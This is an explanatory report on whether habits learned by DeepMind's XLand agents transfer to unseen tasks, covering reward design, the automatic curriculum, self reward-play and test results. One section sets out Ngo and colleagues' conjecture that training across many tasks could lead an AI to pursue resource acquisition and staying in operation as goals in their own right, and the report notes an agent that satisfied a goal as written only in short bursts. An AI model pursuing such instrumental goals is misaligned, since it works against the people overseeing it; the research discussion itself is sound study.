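# Transfer of General Habits to Unseen Tasks, from XLand Agents to Language-Model Agents

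## What does it mean for a learned habit to transfer to an unseen task?

A learned habit transfers when an agent that acquired it on some tasks also produces it on tasks it never practised. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a computer program that acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and is trained by trial and error to collect more reward. Researchers long tested agents in the same environment where they had trained them. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these agents often performed badly on even slightly altered versions of that environment.

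In July 2021, the AI laboratory DeepMind announced agents that seemed to transfer learned habits to unseen tasks. The agents had trained in XLand, a vast family of simulated three-dimensional games, and DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reported that habits such as experimentation appeared in games outside the training set. Whether habits transfer is now also a question for agents built on language models, which work through text and software rather than a simulated body.

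### Reward on one task and on many

What training changes is the agent's policy, the learned function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. In the systems at issue here the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine it completely. The agent plays in episodes, stretches of activity with a start and an end. An XLand episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time, as Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, set it up. At each step the agent earns 1 if its goal currently holds (being near a purple sphere, say) and 0 if not. Training tries to raise the expected value of the discounted sum

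V = E[ γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰·r₉₀₀ ]

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number that makes later rewards count for less when it lies below 1. If γ were 0.99, a reward 100 steps away would count for about 0.37 of an immediate one.

This sum contains no term for searching a room or moving a block out of the way. These actions bring no reward themselves, and they delay the reward and leave fewer steps in which to collect it. They raise the total only if they save more steps in reaching the goal than they take. Behaviour that helps to reach a goal without being the goal is called instrumental. How much of it a task requires depends on the starting position. Stooke and colleagues note that a player who starts beside the purple sphere need only stand still, while a player who starts out of sight of it has to search.

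With many tasks the quantity to be raised becomes an average. Kirk and colleagues describe a collection of tasks by a context c, a seed or list of parameters that fixes everything about one task except the actions open to the agent. If p(c) is the probability of drawing that task, the policy π has the score

R(π) = Σ p(c) · R(π, c)

summed over all contexts. A single set of weights has to serve every task in the sum. A trick that works on one task in a million adds its gain divided by a million, whereas a routine that saves a little time on most tasks adds nearly its whole gain, and this is why training on many tasks favours behaviour that is useful on most of them. The average does not weigh all tasks alike, however. Stooke and colleagues warn that tasks with large attainable rewards dominate it, which was one of their reasons for judging their agents by the spread of scores across tasks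 instead of by the mean.

Averaging over training tasks also determines how much an agent should explore. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained networks with an ideal player that knows how common each kind of task is, updates on what it sees, and always takes the action with the best expected return given its remaining uncertainty. One test problem was a choice between two slot machines with unknown payout rates, where trying the less familiar machine may mean giving up a payout now but provides information for later. After training on many such problems, networks with memory earned virtually the same as the ideal player over episodes of 20 steps. The problems were tiny, chosen because they can be solved exactly, so the result doesn't show that a network in a three-dimensional world would get equally close. It does indicate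 that averaging pushes an agent towards the amount of exploration that earns the best return across the training tasks, weighted by how often each came up.

### A worked example: looking first

In an invented example, an agent has to reach a target in each of a series of simulated rooms. Before setting off, it can look around the room, which takes 5 steps. Looking first saves 40 steps of wandering if the target is hidden from the starting point, and none if it is in plain view. The program that makes the training rooms hides the target in 80% of them. Looking first in every room therefore saves a net 0.8 × 40 − 5 = 27 steps on average, so training will strengthen the habit.

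Now suppose the same agent, with the same weights, enters two new worlds. In one, every target is in plain view, and the habit wastes 5 steps per room. In the other, every target is hidden, and the habit saves 35 steps per room. The habit carries over intact in both cases, so the same habit can transfer well or badly depending on the world.

A more selective agent would look first only when it could not already see the target. The table gives the average number of steps each policy saves per room, compared with never looking first.

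| Policy | Training rooms (80% hidden) | New world, all hidden | New world, all visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always look first | 27 | 35 | −5 |
| Look first only if the target is out of view | 28 | 35 | 0 |

In training, looking first in every room saves an average of 27 steps per room. Looking only when necessary saves just one more, because indiscriminate looking wastes 5 steps in only a fifth of the rooms. A learning process that works from noisy samples may take a long time to learn this refinement, or may never learn it. If the program had hidden only one target in ten, looking first in every room would have added a step on average (0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1), and training would have discouraged it. The break-even point is one hidden target in eight.

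### How new is an unseen task?

In this kind of work, a program makes the training worlds or tasks, so an agent can train on far more of them than people could write. This is called procedural generation. A standard example is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program builds from a seed number. Kirk and colleagues describe the usual protocol, in which researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels the program can produce.

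Nearly all those test levels are new to the agent, but the same program generates them with the same settings. A held-out task is one that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing, and it may still closely resemble the training tasks. An out-of-distribution task is one that the training generator could not produce, or would produce only very rarely. For example, a robot's policy may be trained in a simulator and then run on a real machine. Stooke and colleagues tested on both kinds of task, using a large generated set and a smaller handwritten one. They describe many of the handwritten tasks as out-of-distribution or extremely rare, but a handwritten task is not necessarily out-of-distribution.

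In the looking-first example, the training program could have made any room in the all-visible world, since a fifth of its rooms were of that kind. Only the proportion of such rooms has changed. A habit can therefore go from useful to wasteful without the agent meeting an unfamiliar kind of room, and a researcher who checked each room for novelty would find none.

Tests also differ in how much practice they allow. Zero-shot performance is how well an agent does on its first attempt at a new task, without further training. Kirk and colleagues also rule out any extra data from the test tasks, but they let the policy use everything it has observed in the current episode. An agent with memory can therefore try one thing, see it fail and try another within a single zero-shot attempt. Few-shot adaptation is improvement over a few attempts at a new task while the network's weights stay fixed, so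 the agent has to keep whatever it learns in memory. Neither term covers fine-tuning, in which researchers resume training on the new task and the weights change. If an agent starts looking first only after fine-tuning, it may have learned the habit during fine-tuning rather than transferred it from earlier training.

A score is also a poor measure of whether a habit has transferred. One common measure, the generalisation gap, subtracts an agent's average return on the test tasks from its average return on the training tasks. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly on both. In the all-visible world, an agent that always looks first may reach every target even though looking first doesn't help it. To find out whether a habit has transferred, researchers have to record the behaviour and, separately, whether it helped.

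### Three claims about a habit

In this report, a general habit is a behaviour that is useful on many tasks and that the agent produces on new ones. Stooke and colleagues call these "heuristic behaviours", meaning that they are generally applicable rather than optimal for any one task. The term does not specify what mechanism produces the behaviour. It may be a disposition stored in the weights because it earned reward, which operates without the agent working out again whether it helps. The agent could instead calculate on the spot, predicting that looking over a room will shorten its search and looking because of that prediction. A third possibility is an intrinsic goal, which the agent pursues even when it no longer serves any other goal. Such an agent would look over rooms because seeing the whole room had become one of its goals.

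Evidence about a trained agent can bear on three separate claims: that the behaviour transfers, that a stored disposition produces it, and that the agent values it for its own sake. The third does not require the second. An agent might value a full view of the room and plan afresh each time how to get one, with no stored routine of turning round. Transfer can be established by watching the agent on unseen tasks and comparing how often the behaviour occurs with how often it would occur by chance, or in an agent without the training. Watching the agent succeed will not settle the other two claims, which concern why the behaviour occurs.

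A more promising method is to remove the benefit of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour stops. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. A robot sent for coffee first gets beans, but it could skip that step if the beans were certain to be there. The definition also excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intended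 to get the money but did not intend to destroy the car.

The corresponding test for the looking-first agent is to give it the target's position at the start. If it then goes straight to the target, looking was a means of finding it. If it still looks first, the result is harder to interpret. Perhaps looking served two purposes, such as finding the target and spotting an opponent, and the test removed the need for only one. Ward and colleagues illustrate this problem with Alice, who gives to charity partly to help people, partly to look good and partly for the tax deduction. Their refined definition addresses it by guaranteeing a whole set of outcomes together and requiring that no smaller set would be enough. Alternatively, the agent may look from a stored disposition and not respond to the guarantee at all. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based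 on the agent's own beliefs and utility, provided that the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. A network running a fixed routine meets neither condition, so their result does not cover it. We would expect unnecessary looking from either a habit or an intrinsic goal, so it cannot by itself show that the agent values looking.

Stopping is also ambiguous, because a stored disposition can include its own trigger, such as "turn round if the target is out of view". An agent with that rule will behave sensibly in every room of the worked example without calculating anything. To tell the rule from a calculation, an experimenter needs a case where the trigger is present but turning round isn't the most useful action, such as a room where the target is out of view but a sign on the wall gives its position. An agent that can read the sign and works out what helps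 should follow it, while an agent with only the rule will turn round first.

An agent with an intrinsic goal should behave differently from one that has only learned a routine. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally-represented goals when it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. If an agent favoured a complete view of the room, it would walk round a screen that blocked its view, or find some other new way to see behind it, and would give up reward to do so. An agent that had only learned to turn on the spot would turn as usual and leave the area behind the screen unseen.

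### Why researchers of agents' goals took an interest

DeepMind's announcement said it was "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in its agents' behaviour, because what they did often looked accidental even though it recurred consistently. The work still bore on an older worry, which Ngo and colleagues set out in a position paper that cites the XLand research as a sign of growing generalization across tasks. They assume that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Because many real tasks require resources, training across many such tasks could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them, until a policy pursues resources as a goal in their own right. Ngo and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation,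 help with almost any final goal. If training on many tasks favours whatever helps on most of them, it would be expected to favour these subgoals.

The argument depends on a step from "useful on most tasks" to "pursued for its own sake". Ngo and colleagues offer that step as a conjecture about future systems, and they take no firm stance on how far existing networks have internal goals. The conjecture has some support from a known phenomenon called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Yet Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that variety in training also works against the worry, since a wider range of tasks breaks many of the accidental correlations between reward and other features of the environment. In the invented rooms, leaving more targets in plain view during training would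 penalise needless looking more often and give the agent more reason to learn when to skip it.

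## How was the XLand agent trained?

Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind trained the XLand agent by reinforcement learning on program-generated tasks, which changed as the agent improved. Each task combined a world, a game that set every player's goal, and the policies that controlled the other players. The tasks determined which behaviour earned reward at each stage of training.

### A world, a game and co-players

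To make a world, the program fills a rectangular grid with floor tiles at up to six heights, joined by ramps, following rules about which tiles can be adjacent. It then scatters movable objects (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours) and places up to three players. Each player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for 5 seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for 3 seconds, after which it reappears where it started. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9 by 9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

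The team sampled training worlds unevenly from these layouts. Before training, they ran a separate process in which an agent only had to find one particular object. The program repeatedly took a world from a pool, altered it slightly and let the agent play it 100 times. It added the altered world to the pool if the agent found the object at least once but in fewer than half of the attempts. The pool began as a single open room and came to contain long routes, forks, narrow paths and hidden objects. The team drew training worlds from all stages of this process, so many of them favoured an agent that could search. The generator's rules also excluded worlds with a pit that a player couldn't leave or a target on a raised floor that no ramp reached.

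Each player has a goal made of simple conditions. A condition requires one thing to be near another (within a metre), on a floor of a certain colour, in view of another or held by a player, or it requires one of these not to be true. XLand's players, objects and floors give 212 such conditions before negation. A goal has one or more alternatives, which Stooke and colleagues call options, and each option is a set of conditions that must all be true at once. They calculate that three options of three conditions each give more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

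The last part of a task is its co-players, who can change what the agent should do even if the world and the goals stay the same. Suppose the agent and a co-player both have the goal of holding a purple or yellow sphere. If the co-player walks off with the purple sphere, the agent does best to fetch the yellow one. If the co-player tags the agent on sight, the agent may do better to hide or to tag first. The agent can't see the co-player's goal, so it has to infer it from what the co-player does.

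### From a goal to a reward

One of Stooke and colleagues' example goals has two options. The agent can hold a purple sphere near a yellow sphere, or it can be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere. The table shows four moments from an invented episode, with 1 for an option that is satisfied and 0 for one that isn't.

| Moment | Hold purple, near yellow | Near yellow, opponent in view and not holding it | Reward |
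|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stands beside the yellow sphere, alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An empty-handed opponent comes into view | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent, still close to the yellow sphere, picks up the purple one | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In symbols, if φ is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it does not, the reward at each step is

r = max over options ( min over the conditions in that option of φ )

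An option therefore counts only when all its conditions hold, and one complete option is enough to meet the goal. The simulator checks this at each of the 900 steps. If the goal held only for the last 600 steps, the agent's score would be 600 before discounting. An agent that meets two of an option's three conditions gets 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

At each step, the agent's policy receives a small colour image from the player's viewpoint, readings about its own motion and any object it is holding, its previous action, and its goal. The reward affects the weights during training, but the agent doesn't see it or get any other signal of success during an episode. After putting a pyramid in the right place, for example, the agent has to recognise that it has succeeded by comparing what it can see with its goal. Trial and error within an episode therefore has to rely on this comparison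 instead of the reward.

The team also trained the network to predict, from its observations, which of the conditions in its goal currently held. The simulator supplied the correct answers, so the agent did not have to rely on reward alone to learn to recognise when a goal was satisfied.

The network also compares the options within a goal. One component keeps a running memory of what the agent has observed, without reference to the goal. A goal-attention module combines that memory with the goal and estimates, for each option and for the goal as a whole, how much reward would follow if the agent pursued only that until the end of the episode. It then shifts the network's internal state towards whichever has the highest estimate. In later tests, the agent switched from one option to another partway through an episode. The designers had built the comparison behind that switch into the network,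 but the network still had to learn to make accurate estimates during training.

### Choosing the tasks

The learning algorithm, V-MPO, adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. An agent therefore learns little from a task on which it always scores zero or always does about as well as it could. Most tasks drawn at random from such a large space are too hard or too easy for the agent, so the team used an automatic curriculum, which chose training tasks to suit the agent's current ability.

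Before a proposed task could enter training, the agent played ten episodes of it, and a policy that picked actions at random played ten more. The task had to pass all three tests below. The thresholds are examples from Stooke and colleagues, on the scale of 0 to 900.

| Test | Example of a threshold | What the test removes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom scores high | None of its ten episodes scores above 450 | Tasks it already does well |
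| The agent reliably beats random play | It scores over 2 points more in all ten episodes | Tasks still too hard for it |
| Random play scores low | Random play averages less than 5 | Tasks that call for little skill |

Because of this filter, the mix of training tasks changed with the agent's ability. Tasks in which a player starts beside its target would often fail the tests, since random movement already earns reward there. Stooke and colleagues found that the number of conditions an agent had to change before it could earn any reward rose gradually over training. From the third generation on, the agents also met stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options. These changes resulted from the filter rather than from a schedule set by the team. They meant that in a growing share of training tasks, the agent had to change something in the world to earn any reward.

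Thresholds that work well early in training may work badly later, so the team let them change too. Using population-based training, it trained a group of agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared them on validation tasks kept separate from both training and testing. When one agent was clearly better than another, its weights and thresholds replaced the other's, and the program then randomly changed some of the copied thresholds. This method selects agents and curricula together, because an agent whose thresholds give it unhelpful tasks tends to fall behind and be replaced.

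To compare agents, the team normalised each agent's score on each game by dividing it by an estimate of the best score that any mixture of the team's trained agents could achieve on that game. An agent's 10th percentile is the normalised score that it reaches or exceeds on about nine games in ten, so it reflects how the agent performs on the games where it does worst. From the third generation on, an agent could replace its rival only if it matched or beat the rival at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and was more than 1% ahead on the three combined.

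### Five generations

The team repeated this process five times. Each time, it started a new population and had the new agents imitate the best agent of the previous population while they learned from reward. Imitation lasted for the first 4 billion steps of a generation. The best agent also joined the pool of co-players, which had begun with only a policy that stood still and one that acted at random.

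A new agent was trained to match its teacher's choices only on steps that followed an unrewarded state, so it was not trained to imitate the teacher while its goal was satisfied. Stooke and colleagues explain that they wanted the teacher to help the new agent get started and explore, but did not want the new agent to become a replica.

Restarting with a new generation helped more than training the old one for longer. When the team let the fourth generation run on for as long as the fifth, the fifth still did better, both in its best agent and on average. The team could also change the reward between generations. The first two trained on a reward designed to promote exploration, and the last three on the ordinary reward for keeping the goal satisfied.

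### Self reward-play

Stooke and colleagues call the special reward self reward-play. An agent earns a payment for making its goal true. The episode then continues from where it is, and the next payment comes when the agent makes the goal false again, the next when it makes it true once more, and so on. The team compares this to a contest between two players, one trying to satisfy the goal and the other trying to undo it, in which a single agent plays both parts in turn. The formula is

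r′ = | r_t − r_(t−1) |

where r_t is the ordinary reward at the current step and r_(t−1) the ordinary reward at the step before. The result is 1 whenever the goal has just changed from false to true or from true to false, and 0 at every other step.

The two rewards can favour opposite behaviour. For example, two agents might both have the goal of being near a sphere. Both reach it at the third step of an eight-step episode. One stays there, while the other steps out of range and back. The entries show whether the goal holds at each step.

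| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Ordinary total | Self reward-play total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near the sphere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Steps in and out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The discount factor was 0.99 for most steps, but the team set it to zero whenever the agent earned a reward, so that nothing after the reward counted towards the value of the actions before it. The agent therefore had only the next change to aim for at any moment. Discounting still made a distant change worth less than a near one, which gave the agent a reason to bring the change about quickly.

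Stooke and colleagues explain the need for self reward-play by arguing that ordinary reward can teach an agent to leave things alone. Because the agent doesn't see its reward, it may not know whether its goal already holds, and if it moves something it may lose a reward it was already getting. As an invented example, suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of starting with the goal already satisfied, and that a clumsy push at some object would then break it half of the time. If the goal does not hold, the push would satisfy it one time in twenty. The push has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of ending a stream of reward and a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance of starting one, so under ordinary reward the beginner does better to leave the object alone. Under self reward-play either change is rewarded, so the push has a 14% chance of success. As the agent becomes more skilful, it is more likely to satisfy the goal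 on purpose, and it has less reason to leave things alone.

Self reward-play produced agents that could earn some reward on almost any task but did not keep earning it. At the end of the second generation, the best agent earned reward on at least one step in 91% of the test tasks, a measure Stooke and colleagues call participation, yet its normalised score at the 10th percentile was only 23%. This is expected, since the agent had no incentive to stay in a rewarding state. The third generation, trained on ordinary reward, soon overtook it.

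### What the training depended on

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team ran ablations, experiments that remove a component and measure how much worse the agents become. In one set, on the start of training, agents that learned from scratch with the full early method reached 84% participation on held-out tasks after 16 billion steps. Participation fell substantially as the team removed the task filter, then the zero discount after each reward, then self reward-play altogether. With none of these, the agents failed to learn any meaningful policy.

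Another set of ablations tested the stage in which agents train on ordinary reward, using a setup like that of the third generation. Each agent trained for 20 billion steps, and the team measured the normalised score at the 10th percentile. When the team replaced population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings, the best agent's score fell by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attention network with a simpler one lowered the score by about another 30%. Removing the task filter lowered it by about 65%.

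The paper doesn't make clear whether the last figure is the loss from removing the filter alone or a further loss after the other two. If only the filter was missing, the agent would keep about 35% of its full score. If all three losses apply, each as a share of what was left, it would keep about a fifth (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.35 ≈ 0.2). The filter accounts for the largest loss on both readings. The paper's graphs show the spread among agents within a population, which gives little idea of how much the figures would vary if the team repeated a whole training run.

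These percentages are not directly comparable to the early participation figures. An agent can raise its participation by reaching a rewarding state for a single step, while the 10th percentile depends on how long the agent keeps its goal satisfied on difficult games. Neither measures how often an agent experiments.

### Did experimentation simply emerge?

Stooke and colleagues describe the trained agent's experimentation as emergent and suggest that it is "a potential consequence of an open-ended learning process". In their main example, the agent rearranges three cubes until the arrangement satisfies its goal. Calling this emergent is fair in the sense that nobody wrote a rule for rearranging cubes, the agents had no human demonstrations to copy, and the reward in the last three generations contained no bonus for handling objects.

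Self reward-play makes a stronger reading doubtful. The first two generations were rewarded directly for changing whether the goal held, so for them this behaviour was not instrumental. It could then have passed to the final agent through imitation, since the third generation imitated a teacher trained on self reward-play, the fourth imitated the third, and the fifth imitated the fourth. Imitation applied only after unrewarded steps, so each of these generations was trained to copy what its teacher did while the goal was unmet, which is when an agent would experiment, but not the teacher's habit of undoing a success.

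Ordinary reward could also have produced the behaviour, or at least kept it going. The team saved thirteen copies of the fifth-generation agent at intervals of 10 billion steps, so that generation trained for at least 120 billion steps, and imitation covered about the first 3% of them. If the habit of disturbing objects had reduced reward overall, it would have had a long time to fade. Meanwhile, the task filter was supplying more tasks in which the agent had to change several conditions before it could earn any reward. Experimentation also involves inspecting the result and stopping when it is right, as the agent does in the cube example. Self reward-play would have rewarded the agent for breaking the arrangement up again, so the stopping is more likely to have come from the later generations' reward.

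A reasonable guess is that self reward-play got the agents to handle objects, and that ordinary reward then shaped this into a search that ends when the goal is met. The ablations can't confirm this, because the early ones removed self reward-play but measured participation, and the later ones gave every agent a teacher that had trained on self reward-play. The paper includes neither of two comparisons that would help. The more direct one would take two final agents of similar skill, only one of which descended from agents trained on self reward-play, and count how often each rearranges objects on tasks it has not yet solved. Matching their skill would be hard, because the early agents did much worse without self reward-play. An easier test would count the same behaviour in the best agent of each generation to see whether it grew or shrank once agents were no longer rewarded for change.

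## What did the XLand agent do on tasks it had never seen?

The final XLand agent earned at least some reward on almost every generated test task and on most of the tasks people wrote by hand. In a few recorded episodes, it appeared to experiment and use tools. Stooke and colleagues measured its scores over thousands of tasks but illustrated its habits with selected episodes, so the evidence that its skill transferred is much stronger than the evidence for any one habit.

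### Two sets of test tasks

Each agent in the fifth generation trained for 200 billion steps. DeepMind says this training covered 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from roughly 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

The larger test set consists of 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, each played with 7 different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. Every world contains twelve objects, one for each combination of colour and shape. Each goal has up to three options, and each option has up to three conditions. The team spread the games evenly, from ones where the players always earn reward together to ones where they never can. Of the seven co-players, one stood still, one acted at random, and five were agents that had trained on simpler versions of these tasks.

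During training, the program threw out any world that matched a test world and any game that matched a test game, even if the games matched only after swapping object colours. But a game that differed from a test game in a single condition could still get through, and the program made the training and test tasks in much the same way. The 11,746 test tasks are therefore held out but not out-of-distribution.

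The smaller set has 42 handwritten tasks. Some are versions of well-known games, such as Capture the Flag and King of the Hill. Others pose a physical problem, such as keeping a sphere from rolling down a slope. The training generator could not have made some of these tasks, because their worlds lack the ramps it always supplied. The tasks vary a lot in difficulty, and in one the agent earns reward simply by staying where it starts.

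### How well it scored

The main scores are percentiles of the normalised score, which compares the agent with other trained agents instead of with perfect play. Suppose that in one game the agent keeps its goal satisfied for 600 steps beside a motionless co-player, but for only 280 steps against the toughest one. Its result is the lower figure, 280. If the best mixture of the reference agents gets 250 under the same conditions, the normalised score is 280 / 250 = 112%. Scores above 100% are possible because the reference agents for the test set were fixed in advance and did not include the agent being tested.

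| Measure on the generated test set | Best agent of generation 2 | Final agent, generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score at the median | 79% | 112% |

On half of the games, the final agent did at least 12% better than the best mixture of reference agents, and on about nine games in ten it reached at least 82% of that mixture's level. The reference agents had trained on simpler tasks and may have been well short of the best possible play, so a median of 112% does not mean that the final agent played nearly perfectly.

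Stooke and colleagues examined the 5% of tasks on which the agent never scored and concluded that all were impossible. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a rare fault in the physics simulation had put the target out of reach. Their claim that the agent earned reward on every task a human could solve rests on this analysis, since they describe no trial with human players. The standard for success is also low, because a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

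The agent averaged 585 points on the handwritten tasks. No player can score more than 900, and even a perfect player would score less because reaching the objects takes time, so the agent earned more than 65% of a perfect player's score.

On the generated tasks, the agent's normalised scores were higher for games with more competition, more conditions and more things to change before any reward was possible. Its lead over the reference agents was larger in these games, but that could be because the reference agents did badly, so the higher scores don't show that the agent found the games easier.

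### From the fourth generation to the fifth

Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of the last two generations on several of the handwritten tasks, where it is also easier to see what a higher score consisted of.

| Task | Fourth-generation agent | Fifth-generation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Takes the opponent's cube but often cannot find its way back | Usually brings the cube back to its base |
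| Hide and seek, as seeker | Stands still once the other player is in view | Follows closely and rarely loses sight of the other player |
| Hide and seek, as hider | Moves about with abrupt turns | Moves away, often putting a platform between itself and the seeker |
| Keep a sphere off the bottom floor without holding it | Lifts the sphere and drops it repeatedly, earning reward while it falls | Throws the sphere up the slope and blocks it with its body |

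The fourth-generation agent handled the sphere in a way that satisfied the goal as written but earned reward only in short bursts. The later agent often trapped the sphere between its body and a wall, which let the agent stand still and collect reward for the rest of the episode.

The result was less clear-cut in a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors. A player holding a purple sphere beats one holding a yellow sphere, and the opponent in this task always went for yellow. The fifth-generation agent noticed that the opponent had the yellow sphere and stole it, which also earns reward. Neither agent looked for the purple sphere, although holding it would have let them win without taking the opponent's sphere.

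### Switching to a better option

Stooke and colleagues present three episodes in detail. In one, the agent can satisfy its goal in three ways, two of which are putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. The sphere starts out of sight behind the agent. The agent picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the orange floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, it sees the sphere, changes course and takes the pyramid there instead. It then keeps both objects in view.

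The network's estimates changed along with the agent's behaviour. Before the sphere appeared, the estimate for the whole goal was closest to the estimate for the orange floor. When the sphere came into view, the estimate for the sphere option jumped, and the estimate for the whole goal rose with it because the network is built to compare the options. Across test episodes, the estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as the estimate for every option about 90% of the time, as it should be when any one option is enough to meet the goal.

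The switch depended on a prediction of reward, so it looks more like calculation on the spot than a fixed routine. But the prediction covers only which of the written options to pursue, and the network has no comparable component for working out whether searching a room or moving an object would help.

### A thrown slab becomes a ramp

In the tool-use episode, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor that no ramp reaches, a situation that never arose in training. The agent first moves around the raised block, then starts throwing objects around. About 5 seconds later, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent holds it in place with its freeze gadget. A moment later the agent sees the pyramid beyond the slab, its estimate of future reward rises quickly, and it walks up the slab to the pyramid.

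Stooke and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the agent threw objects. It may have been looking for a ramp hidden under them, which would have made sense in training, where there was always a way up. Or throwing may be what the agent generally does when it has no better action available, a way "to increase the entropy of the environment" by moving things around in case something useful happens. Self reward-play, the reward for change used in the first two generations, could have encouraged this.

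An agent looking for a ramp should move the objects that block its view and stop once it can see the floor beneath them, while an agent that stirs things up should keep throwing even when there is nothing left to uncover. Counting throws in rooms with and without hiding places would help distinguish these two readings, but Stooke and colleagues report no such count.

Neither reading includes a plan to build a ramp, and the order of events gives little support for one. The agent's estimate of future reward rose after the slab had landed, when the pyramid came into view, not when the agent picked the slab up. Freezing the slab looks more deliberate than throwing it, but the gadget was useful in training for stopping rolling objects, so a habit of freezing things that might move could have had the same result. The absence of slabs from XLand goals favours a broad habit of handling objects, because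 it means the agent had never earned reward for putting a slab in a particular place.

DeepMind's announcement includes clips of agents using objects in several different ways to reach the purple pyramid in this world, so the success was not a single accident, but selected clips cannot show how often the agents failed. The appendices don't give a rate for ramp-building either. They list three handwritten tasks with "tool use" in their names, and the agent scored on only one, which had a gap in the floor. It never scored on the task with a wider gap or the one that required using objects to reach a higher floor. Stooke and colleagues don't explain how this last task relates to the world in the episode.

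### Rearranging three cubes

The third episode takes place in a large open room with three cubes within reach. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple cube but not near each other. The solution is roughly a line with the purple cube in the middle.

The logic is easy because three conditions can be true or false in only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, one of which is right. Achieving that combination physically is much harder, because very few of the possible positions of three cubes in a large room produce it.

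The agent begins by bringing the cubes together. At about 10 seconds, the black and yellow cubes are too close to each other. The agent looks at the arrangement and starts moving the cubes again. It repeats this for several dozen seconds. At about 50 seconds, it happens on an arrangement that satisfies the goal, looks it over and leaves the cubes alone. Stooke and colleagues suggest that when the agent cannot solve a task directly, it may fall back on moving objects around and checking whether the goal has been met.

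The most informative part of the episode is that the agent stopped after arranging the cubes correctly. Anything that keeps moving three cubes around will eventually produce a correct arrangement, but it would soon spoil that arrangement unless its behaviour depended on whether the goal held. Yet the agent's estimate of future reward did not rise as one would expect if it had recognised its success, and Stooke and colleagues describe its internal state as "clearly not content". Perhaps another part of the network had detected that the goal was met, or perhaps the agent happened to pause at the right time. One episode cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experimenter could compare, over many episodes, how often the agent moves a cube again after a correct arrangement and after an incorrect one.

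Stooke and colleagues don't give such figures or say how many episodes of the cube task they ran. The hand-written demonstration tasks also make the agent look easier to understand than it usually is. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that the goals in the demonstration video came from games that make sense to humans, while the training goals were randomly generated. When an agent rearranges objects to satisfy an arbitrary combination of conditions, observers will find it much harder to tell experimentation from aimless handling.

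### How the network registers success

The agent never sees its reward, so it needs some internal sign that its goal holds in order to stop at the right moment. Stooke and colleagues looked for this sign in the activity of the agent's neural network. They recorded the activity at 180,000 moments from test episodes and fitted a Kohonen network to it. A Kohonen network is a grid of points, 900 in this case, that an algorithm adjusts until similar patterns of activity fall on the same point or neighbouring ones. For each point, they calculated how often the agent's goal held when the activity fell there. They then tried to predict from the point alone whether the agent was earning reward.

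They scored the guesses by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "true" cases guessed right + share of "false" cases guessed right)

Balanced accuracy prevents a guesser from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. If the goal held at 10% of moments, always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the balanced accuracy would be ½ × (0 + 1) = 50%, the same as a coin toss. The team counted a property as represented if balanced accuracy reached 80%.

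The property of being in a rewarding state passed this test. So did the stricter property of being in a rewarding state and having correctly predicted the conditions that made that state rewarding. The full state of the goal, including conditions for options the agent wasn't pursuing, did not pass. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly tracks what matters to its current option.

The agent could therefore have used a sign of success to end its experiments, but the analysis cannot show that it did. Part of the result is unsurprising, since the team had trained the network directly to predict which of its goal's conditions held. Stooke and colleagues did not test whether the sign controls the behaviour, which would require altering the relevant activity during an episode and seeing whether the agent stopped too early or kept going after a success.

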